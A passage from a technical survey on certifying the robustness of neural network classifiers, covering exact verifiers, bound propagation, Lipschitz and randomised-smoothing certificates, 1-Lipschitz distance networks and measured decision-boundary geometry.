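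*Reluplex* (2017) tested its solver on ACAS Xu, a set of prototype networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs. The paper reported that the solver could handle networks ten times larger than earlier methods could. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three programs each completed all 186 checks, with a limit of 116 seconds per check.

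MIPVerify uses mixed-integer solvers, which represent each ReLU by a variable a that must be 0 or 1. If the ReLU's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output y must satisfy y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua and y ≤ z − l(1 − a). Setting a = 1 forces y = z, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0. The solver can temporarily let a take fractional values to bound many patterns of 0s and 1s at once, and it can often discard them together.

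*Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) introduced GeoCert, which expands a ball around the input through one linear region after another. It keeps a list of the regions' flat sides, sorted by distance from the input, and always takes the nearest. If that side belongs to the decision boundary, GeoCert returns its distance. Otherwise, it enters the region beyond that side and adds the new region's sides to the list.

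In the example, the nearest side is x₁ = 0, at a distance of 0.15. It leads to the quadrant containing the boundary point at 0.6, and the search adds that boundary to the list. The next sides, at 0.2 and 0.25, lead to the two remaining quadrants. The boundary at 0.6 is then the nearest side left, so the search ends. The auditor can stop at any time and still have a valid lower bound, because no boundary point can be closer than the nearest side on the list.

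GeoCert can also use a limit on how fast the score changes. In this example, the score never changes by more than 5 per unit of distance, so from any point where it equals s, the boundary is at least s/5 away. Sorting the sides by distance plus s/5 raises the initial lower bound from zero to 2.4/5 = 0.48, and the search then needs to enter only two of the four regions.

Jordan and colleagues compared GeoCert with a mixed-integer solver on 128 images, using two networks that distinguish handwritten ones from sevens. Both methods are exact, and they agreed on the average Euclidean distance, which was 1.555 for a network with 70 ReLUs and 1.607 for one with 40. Fast-Lip, which gives only a lower bound, returned 1.289 and 1.319, about 82% of the true values, in roughly a hundredth of a second. GeoCert took 4.8 seconds per image on the larger network and 21.9 on the smaller one, while the mixed-integer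 solver took 4.0 and 5.8. Both exact methods were slower on the smaller network, so the number of ReLUs alone is a poor guide to difficulty.

On another network, with 60 ReLUs, neither exact method finished within five minutes. For the five images that Jordan and colleagues list, GeoCert had by then proved distances of 1.36 to 2.50, and the mixed-integer solver 1.0 or 2.0. The solver's figures are low partly because it tested only the radii 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on.

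Exact distances also show how much a search can overestimate the distance to the boundary. On MNIST images, the exact distances from GeoCert were on average 31.6% shorter than those from Carlini and Wagner's penalty search. The comparisons in earlier sections couldn't reveal such errors, because they measured each search against the best distance any search had found.

### Why some networks defeat every exact method

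Deciding whether a ReLU network's label changes within a given maximum-norm distance is NP-complete. Brau and colleagues credit this result to Katz and colleagues, who developed Reluplex. The problem is hard because such a network can encode 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values meets every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "a or b or not c".

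Here 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The condition "a or b or not c" fails only if a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1. The ReLU max(0, c − a − b) equals 1 in that case and 0 in the other seven, so the network needs one such ReLU for each condition. It also needs a penalty for values between 0 and 1. For each variable x, the expression max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1) gives the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1.

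The sum of all these terms is 0 at any choice that meets every condition. If no choice does, the sum is at least 1 everywhere in the cube where each variable runs from 0 to 1. In that case, if every variable is rounded to the nearer of 0 and 1, some condition fails and its ReLU equals 1. Undoing the rounding lowers that ReLU by no more than it adds in penalties, so the sum is still at least 1.

Suppose the score is the total minus one half, and the starting input is the centre of the cube, where the score is positive. The cube contains exactly the inputs within a maximum-norm distance of one half from its centre. The label changes somewhere in the cube exactly when some choice meets all the conditions. A verifier that was always fast would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and with it every other problem in the class NP, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. Jordan and colleagues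 cite a proof that even approximating the distance is hard in the ℓ₁ norm.

This result concerns the worst case, and many networks are much easier. The 2026 competition included 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT problems with 2 to 100 variables, and four programs solved them all.

### Bounding the score layer by layer

The fastest verifiers compute a lower bound on the score within the ball rather than its exact minimum. If that bound is positive, the label cannot change.

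The simplest version tracks an interval for each quantity. Within 0.5 of the input (−0.15, 0.2), x₁ is at most 0.35 and x₂ is at most 0.7, so the score is at least 3 − 1.4 − 2.1 = −0.5. Because this bound is negative, it does not guarantee a radius of 0.5. The bound is too low because it combines the highest x₁ with the highest x₂, and no input within that distance has both. The largest radius that intervals alone can prove is 0.43.

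The CROWN family of methods keeps track of how each quantity depends on the inputs by bounding it with linear functions. For x₁ between −0.65 and 0.35, the ReLU max(0, x₁) lies on or below the straight line 0.35(x₁ + 0.65), which meets it at both ends. Similarly, max(0, x₂) is at most 0.7(x₂ + 0.3). Substituting both lines gives

f ≥ 1.46 − 1.4x₁ − 2.1x₂.

The lowest value of the right-hand side within the ball is about −0.01, so the proof narrowly fails at a radius of 0.5 but succeeds at 0.49. In deeper networks, a method also needs a line below each ReLU, and a range of slopes is valid for that line. A version called α-CROWN adjusts these slopes to get the best final bound.

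Branch and bound reduces the remaining looseness by splitting the problem according to whether a chosen ReLU is on or off, then bounding each case separately. If x₁ is at most zero, the score in the example is at least 3 − 2.1 = 0.9. If x₁ is at least zero, max(0, x₁) equals x₁, and the score is at least 0.29. Both bounds are positive, so one split proves the radius of 0.5. Further splits would bring the proven radius as close to 0.6 as the auditor likes. β-CROWN builds the on-or-off conditions into the bounds, so it can process many cases quickly on graphics processors.

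### What verifiers can handle

α,β-CROWN, which combines these methods, won the 2026 competition. It scored 2,344 out of a possible 2,400 in the main track and solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%. Vibecheck, which two developers wrote over two months with an AI coding assistant, came second and solved 3,108. PyRAT came third and solved 2,679. A simple entry that used α-CROWN and a gradient search but no splitting solved 1,551, which suggests how much splitting contributes.

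The results of α,β-CROWN on four sets of problems show that the number of parameters doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16, for ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

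Some of the VGG16 problems allow changes to only a single pixel, so that result is less impressive than it looks. The overall figure of 94% also isn't a success rate for typical images, because nearly a third of the problems come from one set of tiny text classifiers, and the CIFAR-100 set excludes images that basic CROWN could already verify.

Ladner and colleagues also describe six image classifiers whose training made them easier to verify. One of them labeled 85.4% of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images correctly. For 60.3% of the images, the label was correct and provably stable against changes of up to 2/255 per pixel. Another 14.3% of the checks were unfinished after 1,000 seconds, so the true share of correct and stable labels may be higher.

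Verifiers can be wrong. The organisers counted 94 results from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed program, and one from α,β-CROWN as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. They usually discover a false proof only if another program finds a counterexample. ACT reported proofs for all 200 of the vision transformer problems, far more than any other program. However, the designers of that set had removed most images with known counterexamples, so the organisers had little chance of detecting a false proof.

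Many proofs also treat the network as if it used exact arithmetic, but computers round, so an input very close to the boundary can get different labels on different machines. Before relying on a certificate, an auditor can run a strong search for counterexamples inside the certified radius. Finding a clear one would refute the proof, although finding none wouldn't confirm it.

### A certificate from the Lipschitz constant

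A Lipschitz constant gives a lower bound without any search through cases. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the function from inputs to the whole list of logits, with both measured by Euclidean length. A change of length r in the input then moves the logits by a vector v of length at most Lr. The predicted class loses ground to a rival by at most the sum of the sizes of two entries of v. That sum is largest for a given length when the two entries are equal in size and the rest are zero, and it is then √2 times the length of v. The gap between the top two logits therefore shrinks by at most √2·Lr, and the label cannot change within

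(top logit − second logit) / (√2·L).

The factor √2 disappears if L applies directly to the difference between two logits, as it does for the score f in the example. The steepest gradient of f anywhere is (−4, −3), with length 5, so the certificate is 2.4/5 = 0.48.

Finding the exact Lipschitz constant of a large network is hard, so the usual shortcut is to multiply the constants of its layers. A linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch any vector, and a ReLU never magnifies a change. Suppose we add a layer to the example network so that the first layer multiplies x₁ by 1.6, the second divides it by 1.6 and the third applies the weights −4 and −3. This leaves every input's score unchanged, but the layer constants are 1.6, 1 and 5. Their product is 8, so the certificate drops to 2.4/8 = 0.3, the figure used at the start of this section.

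The product is too large because it multiplies the most that each layer can stretch a change, as if every layer passed the change on in the direction that the next layer stretches most. In this network, the first layer magnifies only changes in x₁, which the second layer shrinks. The excess can grow with every layer. If ten layers each have a constant of 3, the product is 59,049, and a logit gap of 10 certifies a radius of about 0.0001. If the network's true constant were 30, the same gap would certify 0.24.

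A better estimate of the Lipschitz constant L has limited benefit, because ordinary training does nothing to keep L small or to move the boundary away from the data. Networks trained to have a small L avoid this problem, and each certificate takes only one forward pass.

### CLEVER's sampled estimate

A constant that holds over the whole input space can be much larger than necessary for one input. CLEVER, a method from Weng and colleagues, instead estimates the maximum gradient length of the difference between two logits within a chosen radius R of the input. It computes the gradient at many random points in this ball, records the largest length in each batch, and fits an extreme value distribution to these maxima to get the estimate. It then divides the logit difference at the input by the estimate and returns the result or R, whichever is smaller.

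This calculation would give a valid lower bound if it used the true maximum, but a sampled maximum gives only an estimate, which Brau and colleagues note depends heavily on the number of gradients computed. If the samples miss a small steep region, the estimated maximum gradient is too low and the calculated distance is too high.

Ian Goodfellow objected in 2018 that gradient masking can make CLEVER exceed the true distance. For the earlier model that rounds each feature to the nearest 0.1 before computing a linear score, the sampled gradients would all be zero, so CLEVER would return R. With the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, the input (3, 4) and R = 10, CLEVER would return 10, although the boundary is about 4 away. The proof behind CLEVER doesn't apply to this model, because a score that jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant.

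Weng and colleagues responded by extending CLEVER to use a smooth approximation of such a step when computing gradients. This works if the auditor knows about the step and can replace it. The estimate is still not a certificate, because random samples can miss a steep region.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for almost any classifier, including very large ones, but only by replacing it with a new classifier. The new one adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times, asks the original classifier for a label each time and returns the most common label. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each feature, and let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label. If p is above one half, the smoothed label cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

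σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normally distributed quantity falls with probability p.

The worst case is an original classifier with a flat boundary. If noisy copies of an input stay on its side of the boundary with probability p, the input is exactly σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from the boundary, and moving it that far toward the boundary reduces the probability to one half. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, shows that no other shape of decision region with the same initial p makes this probability fall faster as the input moves.

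Nobody knows p exactly, so the auditor has to estimate it from a sample. Suppose σ = 0.5 and all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label. If p were below 0.9931, the chance of a unanimous result would be less than one in a thousand. So with 99.9% confidence, p is at least 0.9931, and the radius is 0.5 × 2.46 = 1.23. With 10,000 unanimous copies the radius rises only to 1.60, so the number of copies needed grows quickly as the guaranteed radius increases.

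Brau and colleagues stress that the guarantee covers the smoothed classifier, not the original. For example, a model with one feature might give the first label to every value except those between 50.01 and 50.02. An input of 50 is then only 0.01 from the boundary. But with σ = 0.5, about 99.2% of its noisy copies get the first label, so the formula gives a radius of 1.2 for the smoothed classifier. The noise averages away the narrow region that an auditor of the original model might most want to find.

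An auditor can compute a smoothed radius with label-only access, which makes the method attractive when the owner won't reveal the weights. However, the radius applies to real decisions only if the owner makes them with the smoothed classifier.

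## Networks built to output their distance to the boundary

For most networks, finding the distance to the boundary takes a search or a proof for each input. A designer can instead build a network whose score never exceeds the distance to its own boundary, and train it to bring the score as close to that distance as possible. One forward pass then gives a useful lower bound on the distance. This works only for models built this way, so it helps an organisation choosing a model more than an auditor examining one already in use.

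### Layers that preserve length

A change in the input passes through each layer in turn, so the whole network is 1-Lipschitz if no layer magnifies changes. The simplest way to ensure this for a linear layer is to divide its weights by the largest factor by which they stretch any vector. This may greatly shrink changes in other directions. For example, a layer that doubles x₁ and halves x₂ becomes one that keeps x₁ and divides x₂ by four. After ten such layers, a change of length 1 in x₂ has shrunk to about a millionth. The score then hardly responds to x₂ and greatly understates the distance to any boundary in that direction.

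An orthogonal layer avoids this because it only rotates or reflects vectors, which preserves their length. Ordinary training steps move the weights W away from orthogonality, but replacing W with W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)), where I is the identity matrix, moves them back toward it. If W stretches one of its principal directions by a factor s, the new factor is s(3 − s²)/2. Repeating the replacement four times changes a factor of 0.5 to 0.69, 0.87, 0.975 and then 0.999.

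In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau and colleagues sort the methods by where they impose the constraint. Some add a penalty to the training loss, which leaves the weights only close to orthogonal, so the Lipschitz constant can slightly exceed one. Most compute the weights from unconstrained numbers with a formula whose result always meets the constraint. A few change the training algorithm so that every update keeps the weight matrices orthogonal.

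None of these methods makes a standard attention layer 1-Lipschitz. Attention, the main component of transformers, multiplies the input by weights that depend on the input, so its output can change arbitrarily fast. Researchers have proposed Lipschitz substitutes for attention, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional image classifiers.

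### Why ordinary ReLUs shrink gradients

A ReLU blocks a change when it is off. Suppose half the ReLUs in each layer are off and the gradient is spread evenly over all of them. Each layer then removes half of the gradient's squared length, so only 1/32 of its length is left after ten layers. The score is still a lower bound on the distance to the boundary, but a very loose one.

The absolute value has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so it preserves the gradient's length. In their work on unitary-gradient networks, Brau and colleagues show that any function applied to each unit separately must have slopes of 1 or −1 to do this. Sorting units in pairs, with the larger number first, also preserves length because it only reorders the numbers, but it takes more computation. When Brau and colleagues replaced the original activations of three other 1-Lipschitz networks with absolute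 values, accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points.

For example, the score |x| − 1 is the exact signed distance to a boundary at −1 and 1, and a single absolute-value unit can compute it. A network of plain ReLUs has to compute |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and the linear layers before and after the ReLUs each have a Lipschitz constant of √2. Scaling each layer's constant down to one gives |x|/2. The score |x|/2 − 1/2 keeps the boundary in the same place but is only half the signed distance.

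ReLUs work better in a residual layer, which adds its input to its output. In one dimension, the residual layer x − 2max(0, x) equals −|x|, so its slope is always 1 or −1. Coiffier and Béthune (2024) use layers of this type in *1-Lipschitz Neural Distance Fields*. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb have since proved that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLUs can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region.

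### A loss that rewards distance

These layers put a ceiling on the score but not a floor. A score of zero everywhere is also 1-Lipschitz. Training therefore has to push the score up towards the true distance, and the hinge-Kantorovich-Rubinstein loss does this. For an input x with score f(x) and a label y of 1 or −1, the loss is

λ·max(0, m − y·f(x)) − y·f(x).

The last term, −y·f(x), falls as the score grows on the correct side. An unconstrained network could reduce it without limit by scaling up its scores, but a 1-Lipschitz network can reduce it only by making the score change as fast as the constraint allows between the two classes. The term is named after Kantorovich and Rubinstein, whose theorem relates its lowest possible average to the distance between two distributions.

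The first term, the hinge loss, penalises every example whose score is not at least m on the correct side, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

Suppose one class is spread evenly over the values from 0 to 1 and the other over the values from 3 to 4. Every score of the form c − x gives the same average for the last term, because raising c improves the first class's contribution by as much as it worsens the second's. Under that term alone, a boundary at 0.5 or even at 10 would do as well as one between the classes. With m = 1, the hinge is zero for all examples only when c = 2, which puts the boundary midway between the classes. Béthune and colleagues prove in *Pay attention to your loss* that without the hinge, the best 1-Lipschitz scores can misclassify almost half the data even when the classes don't overlap.

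### Learning the edge of a single class

In *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Béthune, Novello and colleagues (2023) use this loss to detect anomalies. Their network should give a positive score inside the region that normal data occupy and a negative score outside it. The size of the score should equal the distance to the region's edge. Since they have no examples of anomalies, they generate artificial ones, called negatives.

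The theorem assumes that the negatives fill a bounded box except for the region of normal data and a gap of width 2ε around it. If m = ε, the 1-Lipschitz function with the lowest expected loss equals the signed distance to the edge of the normal region, plus m, at every normal point and every negative. For a small m, this is nearly the signed distance. Training requires no known distances, only labels marking each point as normal or negative.

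The assumption about the negatives is hard to satisfy. In the example with two intervals, suppose the normal data are the values from 0 to 1 and the negatives cover only the values from 3 to 4. The score 2 − x is then 12 for an input of −10, so the network rates that input as more normal than any normal example. Negatives on the left would prevent this, but filling the space with negatives quickly becomes impossible as features are added. With ten features that each run from 0 to 1, a grid with a spacing of 0.1 has more than ten billion points. An MNIST image has 784 features.

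Béthune and colleagues therefore try to put the negatives where they matter most. They first train the network on random points in the box. They then use first-order steps to move random points part of the way towards the current boundary, and continue training on the results. They prove that negatives that meet the assumption still meet it after such a move. But a finite sample doesn't fill the box, so the trained network only approximates the ideal described by the theorem. The score is still a lower bound on the distance to the network's own boundary, which may not be the edge of the normal data.

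The theorem also allows any positive λ. Coiffier and Béthune's version is stricter and requires the hinge term to be exactly zero. The difference matters when many negatives surround a small cluster of normal examples. If λ is small, the network can lower its total loss by misclassifying the cluster, because this improves the scores of all the negatives nearby.

In the image experiments, each network learned one class of MNIST or CIFAR-10 and had to distinguish new images of that class from images of the other nine. The results below are average AUROCs. The AUROC is the probability that a random normal image scores higher than a random anomaly, and guessing gives 50%.

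| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Lipschitz signed distance | 95.5% | 57.4% |
| Deep SVDD, another neural method | 94.8% | 64.8% |
| One-class support vector machine | 91.3% | 64.8% |
| Isolation forest | 92.3% | 55.4% |
| 1-Lipschitz signed distance, certified for changes up to 0.14 | 78.4% | 38.4% |

The last row gives a guarantee that the other methods can't. Changing an input by a distance of 0.14 moves a 1-Lipschitz score by at most 0.14, so the worst case lowers every normal input's score and raises every anomaly's score by that amount. Even then, the network ranks most pairs of normal and anomalous inputs correctly on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 the certified figure is worse than guessing, although real attacks may do less damage than the bound allows.

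On 19 tables of non-image data, the method's average rank was 7.1 out of 15, compared with 4.5 for isolation forests, the best method. Béthune and colleagues tried four values of m and reported the best result, which probably makes their method look slightly better than it is. When they trained on photographs of cats and used dogs as anomalies, the AUROC barely exceeded 55%. They point to a known weakness of Euclidean distance between pixels, which is often a poor measure of whether two pictures show the same kind of thing. A network could output these distances perfectly and still detect anomalies poorly.

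### The unitary-gradient network

Brau and colleagues designed a multi-class classifier in which the difference between any two scores has a gradient of length one almost everywhere. By the chain rule, this gradient is the difference between two rows of the last layer's weights, multiplied by each earlier layer's matrix of derivatives, J. They therefore require any two rows of the last layer's weights to differ by a vector of length one, and each J to satisfy JJᵀ = I, so that it preserves the length of any gradient passing back through it.

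The first condition prevents a layer from having more outputs than inputs. Image classifiers usually break this rule by expanding three colour channels into many more. The unitary-gradient network rearranges each 2 × 2 block of pixels into separate channels, which quadruples the number of channels and halves the image's width and height. Five such steps turn a 32 × 32 colour image into 3,072 channels of one pixel each. The design leaves out batch normalisation, a common rescaling step that doesn't preserve gradient length. It also leaves out residual connections, because it was unclear whether they could preserve it.

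Brau and colleagues tried two versions of the last layer. One divides orthogonal rows of length one by √2, so the squared length of the difference between any two rows is ½ + ½ = 1. The other adjusts the rows numerically until all the differences have length one. In both versions, the rows are the corners of a regular shape with edges of length one, such as an equilateral triangle for three classes. Adding the same vector to every row changes all the scores equally, which leaves every label the same. The two versions can therefore represent the same classifiers, provided that the last layer has at least as many inputs as classes. Their average accuracies on ordinary CIFAR-10 images differed by at most 0.3 points.

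With the original pixel values, the unitary-gradient networks labelled 69% to 71% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and three earlier 1-Lipschitz networks labelled 66% to 72% correctly. Standardising the pixel values raised accuracy to 72% to 73% for the unitary-gradient networks and 78% to 79% for the others. Enlarging the images to 256 × 256 gave the later blocks more pixels to process and raised the best unitary-gradient result to 78.5%.

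The network trained on enlarged images also had the highest certified accuracy at every certificate size tested up to 0.5. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly with a certificate of at least a given size. The comparison overstates this network's advantage, because enlarging a 32 × 32 image to 256 × 256 by repeating pixels makes every change to the original eight times as long. A certificate of 0.5 on the large image therefore covers changes of only about 0.06 to the original. The other networks shrank the large images by keeping one pixel from each 8 × 8 block. Averaging each block instead would have produced the same small images and made their certificates eight times larger.

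The evidence on distance is stronger. For correctly classified images, Brau and colleagues divided the lower bound from the scores by the distance that a long search found:

| Network | Standardised pixels, no limits on the search | Original pixels, search limited to valid images |
|---|---|---|
| Unitary-gradient networks | 0.96 | 0.70 to 0.71 |
| LipConvNet5 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| LargeConvNet | 0.44 | 0.46 |
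| ResNet9 | 0.26 | 0.34 |

The true distance lies between the score and the search result, so a ratio of 0.96 means both are close to it. The ratio is lower in the last column partly because the nearest boundary point can have pixel values below 0 or above 1. A search limited to valid images then has to go further, but the score doesn't change. The two columns also use different search methods and pixel scales, so the limit may not explain the whole difference.

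### Where unit gradients fall short

A smooth score with unit gradients around its whole boundary gives the exact distance only in some region near that boundary, and a score with kinks can be wrong even there. The earlier example of such an error, min(x₁, x₂), is a unitary-gradient network with a single sorting unit.

The error can be much larger further from the boundary. Consider the score

f(x) = ||x| − 1| − 1.5,

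which takes two absolute-value units. Its slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at −1, 0 and 1, and its only boundary points are −2.5 and 2.5. At x = 2 the score is −0.5, which is exact. At x = 0 the score is also −0.5, but the boundary is 2.5 away. The first absolute value folds the line at 0 and the second folds it again at −1 and 1. On the way from 0 to the boundary, the score first moves away from zero and then comes back.

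An auditor can often detect this with one more query. If the score were exact, the point x − f(x)∇f(x) would be on the boundary. From x = 2, this formula gives 2.5, where the score is zero, so the distance is at most 0.5. The score's absolute value at x = 2 is also a lower bound of 0.5, so the distance is exactly 0.5. From x = 0.1, where the score is −0.6, the formula gives −0.5, where the score is −1. That point is not on the boundary, so the auditor knows that the distance from 0.1 is more than 0.6 and can start a search.

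### A test with known distances

Networks that output their distance to the boundary can be tested directly on three-dimensional objects, because the true distances can be computed. A neural distance field is a network that takes a point in space and returns its signed distance to an object's surface. It is in effect a classifier with three features and two labels, inside and outside.

Coiffier and Béthune train such networks with the hinge-Kantorovich-Rubinstein loss, using only the two labels. They prove that if the hinge term is zero and no training points lie within m of the surface, the 1-Lipschitz function that minimizes this loss gives the exact distance at every point more than m from the surface and is wrong by at most 2m at closer points. They use m = 0.01 for objects scaled to fit a box with sides of length 1. A smaller m would allow more detail, but the network would need many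 more parameters and its training would be less stable.

In a test of one object at 100,000 random points, the 1-Lipschitz network never overstated the distance to its own surface, whereas the ordinary networks sometimes did, even though they were trained on true distances. The 1-Lipschitz network's gradient norm was below one near the medial axis, where the true distance has a kink. On other objects, the method lost fine detail, such as parts of a wicker chair, and closed the open ends of a shirt's sleeves.

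A field that never overstates the distance to its own surface can still overstate the distance to the real object. Where the learned surface lies slightly inside the real one, for instance, points just outside the object are closer to the real surface than to the learned one. Ludwig and Campen (2026), in *Strictly Conservative Neural Distance Fields*, measured how often fields overstate the distance to the real object, using 23 objects and five million points for each. Coiffier and Béthune's method overstated it at 3.25% of points outside the object on average and at 18.3% for the worst object. Ludwig and Campen also measured points inside two of the objects, and the distance was too high in 93% and 82% of the interior.

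Ludwig and Campen prevent such errors outside the object by covering it with balls. Ball i has centre cᵢ and radius rᵢ, and the score f is 1-Lipschitz and should be negative inside the object. If f(cᵢ) ≤ −rᵢ for every ball, then f never exceeds the distance to the object. For any point x at distance d from the object, the nearest point of the object lies in some ball i, so x is at most d + rᵢ from cᵢ. Because f is 1-Lipschitz, f(x) ≤ f(cᵢ) + d + rᵢ ≤ d. Checking a finite number of centres therefore guarantees the bound everywhere. If a check fails, subtracting a large enough constant from f makes them all succeed, and training can then reduce the resulting error without breaking the condition.

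| Average over 23 objects | 1-Lipschitz field | Strictly conservative field |
|---|---|---|
| Outside points with too high a distance | 3.25% | 0% |
| Absolute error | 0.014 | 0.018 |
| Relative error | 12.5% | 11.0% |
| Extra volume inside the learned surface | 39% | 23% |

The conservative field is less accurate in absolute terms but more accurate close to the object, where relative errors matter most. In a timing test on one object, it took about ten times as long to train to the same relative error. Ludwig and Campen combine two conservative fields to get distances on both sides of the surface. The combined score is zero throughout a thin band around the surface, so it doesn't show which side a point in that band is on.

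The weaker guarantee is enough when a 1-Lipschitz classifier makes the decisions itself, but not when an auditor trains a 1-Lipschitz network to copy a deployed model, because the guarantee applies only to the network's own boundary. If the deployed model starts approving applicants at an income of 50 and the copy starts at 48, the copy may give an applicant with an income of 60 a score of 12, although a fall of 10 would reverse the real decision. Covering the deployed model's refusals with balls would fix this in principle, but the auditor would have to prove that the balls leave out no refusal, which is itself a verification problem. The number of balls needed also grows very quickly with the number of features, and one of Ludwig and Campen's covers already used more than eight million in three dimensions.

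### Whether the constraint costs accuracy

In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune and colleagues argue that 1-Lipschitz networks can be as accurate as ordinary ones, which critics had doubted, because dividing a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant, as described earlier, leaves its accuracy unchanged. They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with randomly assigned labels. This shows that such a network can fit extremely complicated boundaries, but a network that memorises random labels hasn't learned anything useful for new images.

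They attribute much of the poor accuracy in earlier work to the training loss. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, is low only when the network gives the correct label a probability close to one. If every input is within 1 of the boundary, a two-class 1-Lipschitz score has a size of at most 1, so the probability is at most 0.73 and the loss is at least 0.31, even if every label is correct. The network can still lower its loss by moving the boundary away from the many easy examples, even when this misclassifies a few hard ones. Multiplying the score by 10 before computing the probability raises the maximum to 0.99995 and removes most of this incentive. With a well-tuned multiplier or hinge-loss margin, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 validation images.

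Networks built to output their distance to the boundary need not be less accurate, but there is still a trade-off between accuracy and large certificates. Among all classifiers with the highest possible accuracy, the signed distance to the best boundary gives the largest certificates. Larger certificates require accepting more errors. A very high multiplier makes the network behave like an ordinary one, while a very low multiplier makes it maximise the average signed score with little weight on errors.

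Brau and colleagues illustrate the constraint's effect with one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer network's top score exceeded its second-highest by 10.2, but the image was only about 0.07 from the boundary. A 1-Lipschitz network certified a radius of about 0.24 for the same image.

They don't rank the current designs, because the best choice depends on the memory and computing power available and on the radius required. Recent progress has come partly from more training data. Adding artificial images raised certified accuracy by up to 8 percentage points, and Prach and Lampert found that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 points. At that rate, a gain of 20 points would take sixteen times as much data. Networks have also grown, and LipNeXt, a 2026 design, extends the approach to billions of parameters.

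Software errors have also made some certificates wrong. Tobler and colleagues found flaws in the published code for one kind of certified network. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images for changes of up to 1.58, although an attack found boundary points closer than that for most of the images. One common source of error is the power method, which estimates how much a layer can stretch a vector by applying its weights repeatedly. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives a Lipschitz constant that is too small and a certificate that is too large. LipNeXt trains with reduced numerical precision, so its guarantee also depends on rounding errors. An auditor should therefore check how the software computes the bound, not just whether the design is 1-Lipschitz on paper.

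### Gradients as explanations

The gradient of an exact signed distance lies along the line to the nearest boundary point, so it shows which small combined change to the input features would reverse the decision.

The ratios for the unitary-gradient network give a rough measure of how close it comes to this. Along the straight line from an input to a boundary point, a score with unit gradients falls at a rate equal to the cosine of the angle between its gradient and the line, so the total fall divided by the line's length is the average cosine. The ratio of 0.96 therefore means that the cosine averages at least 0.96, which corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees. This average covers the whole line, so the gradient at the input itself may make a larger angle with it.

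Béthune and colleagues call the gradients of 1-Lipschitz networks smooth and interpretable, and credit this finding to Serrurier and colleagues. Their own evidence is a set of images they made by starting from random noise and following the gradient to the learned boundary in 64 steps. Such images can show what a network accepts as normal, including its mistakes, without a separate visualisation tool. They are weak evidence about how well the gradients explain individual decisions, because judging the images is subjective and doesn't test whether a person could use them to predict what the model will do.

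Béthune and colleagues also report that different attacks on networks trained with this loss tend to find the same altered images. This suggests that the direction to the boundary depends less on the choice of attack than it does for ordinary networks, so two auditors are more likely to give the same explanation. The explanation still depends on how the designer scaled the features.

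## The measured shape of trained networks' boundaries

Nothing limits how sharply an ordinary network's boundary can bend, so researchers have to measure its shape. The results affect how much an auditor can conclude from a single distance or direction.

### Many directions lead to a nearby boundary

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured how many different directions lead from an image to a nearby boundary. They used two CIFAR-10 classifiers of the same general design, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, each trained with and without adversarial training. They chose 100 test images, ten per class, that the networks classified correctly.

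For each image, a search looked for the shortest change that altered the label and kept every pixel valid. It then looked for the shortest such change perpendicular to the first, then the shortest perpendicular to both, and so on up to a limit of 50, which it reached for every image. A flat boundary between two classes would allow only one such change, because any direction perpendicular to the shortest runs parallel to the boundary. If all the boundaries between ten classes were flat, an exact search that ignored the pixel limits could find at most nine, one for each rival class.

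For ResNet-50, Paiton and colleagues report accuracy after changes of various lengths in the first ten directions. Dividing by the accuracy on unaltered images gives the number of images, out of 100, with a boundary point within each distance:

| Distance | Ordinary, first direction | Ordinary, tenth direction | Adversarial training, first direction | Adversarial training, tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
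| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

In the ordinary network, nearly every image has ten perpendicular directions that reach the boundary within 0.25. Adversarial training raised the median distance in the first direction from between 0.1 and 0.25 to between 0.5 and 1. (The abstract could be read as saying that it reduced distances, but the results show an increase.)

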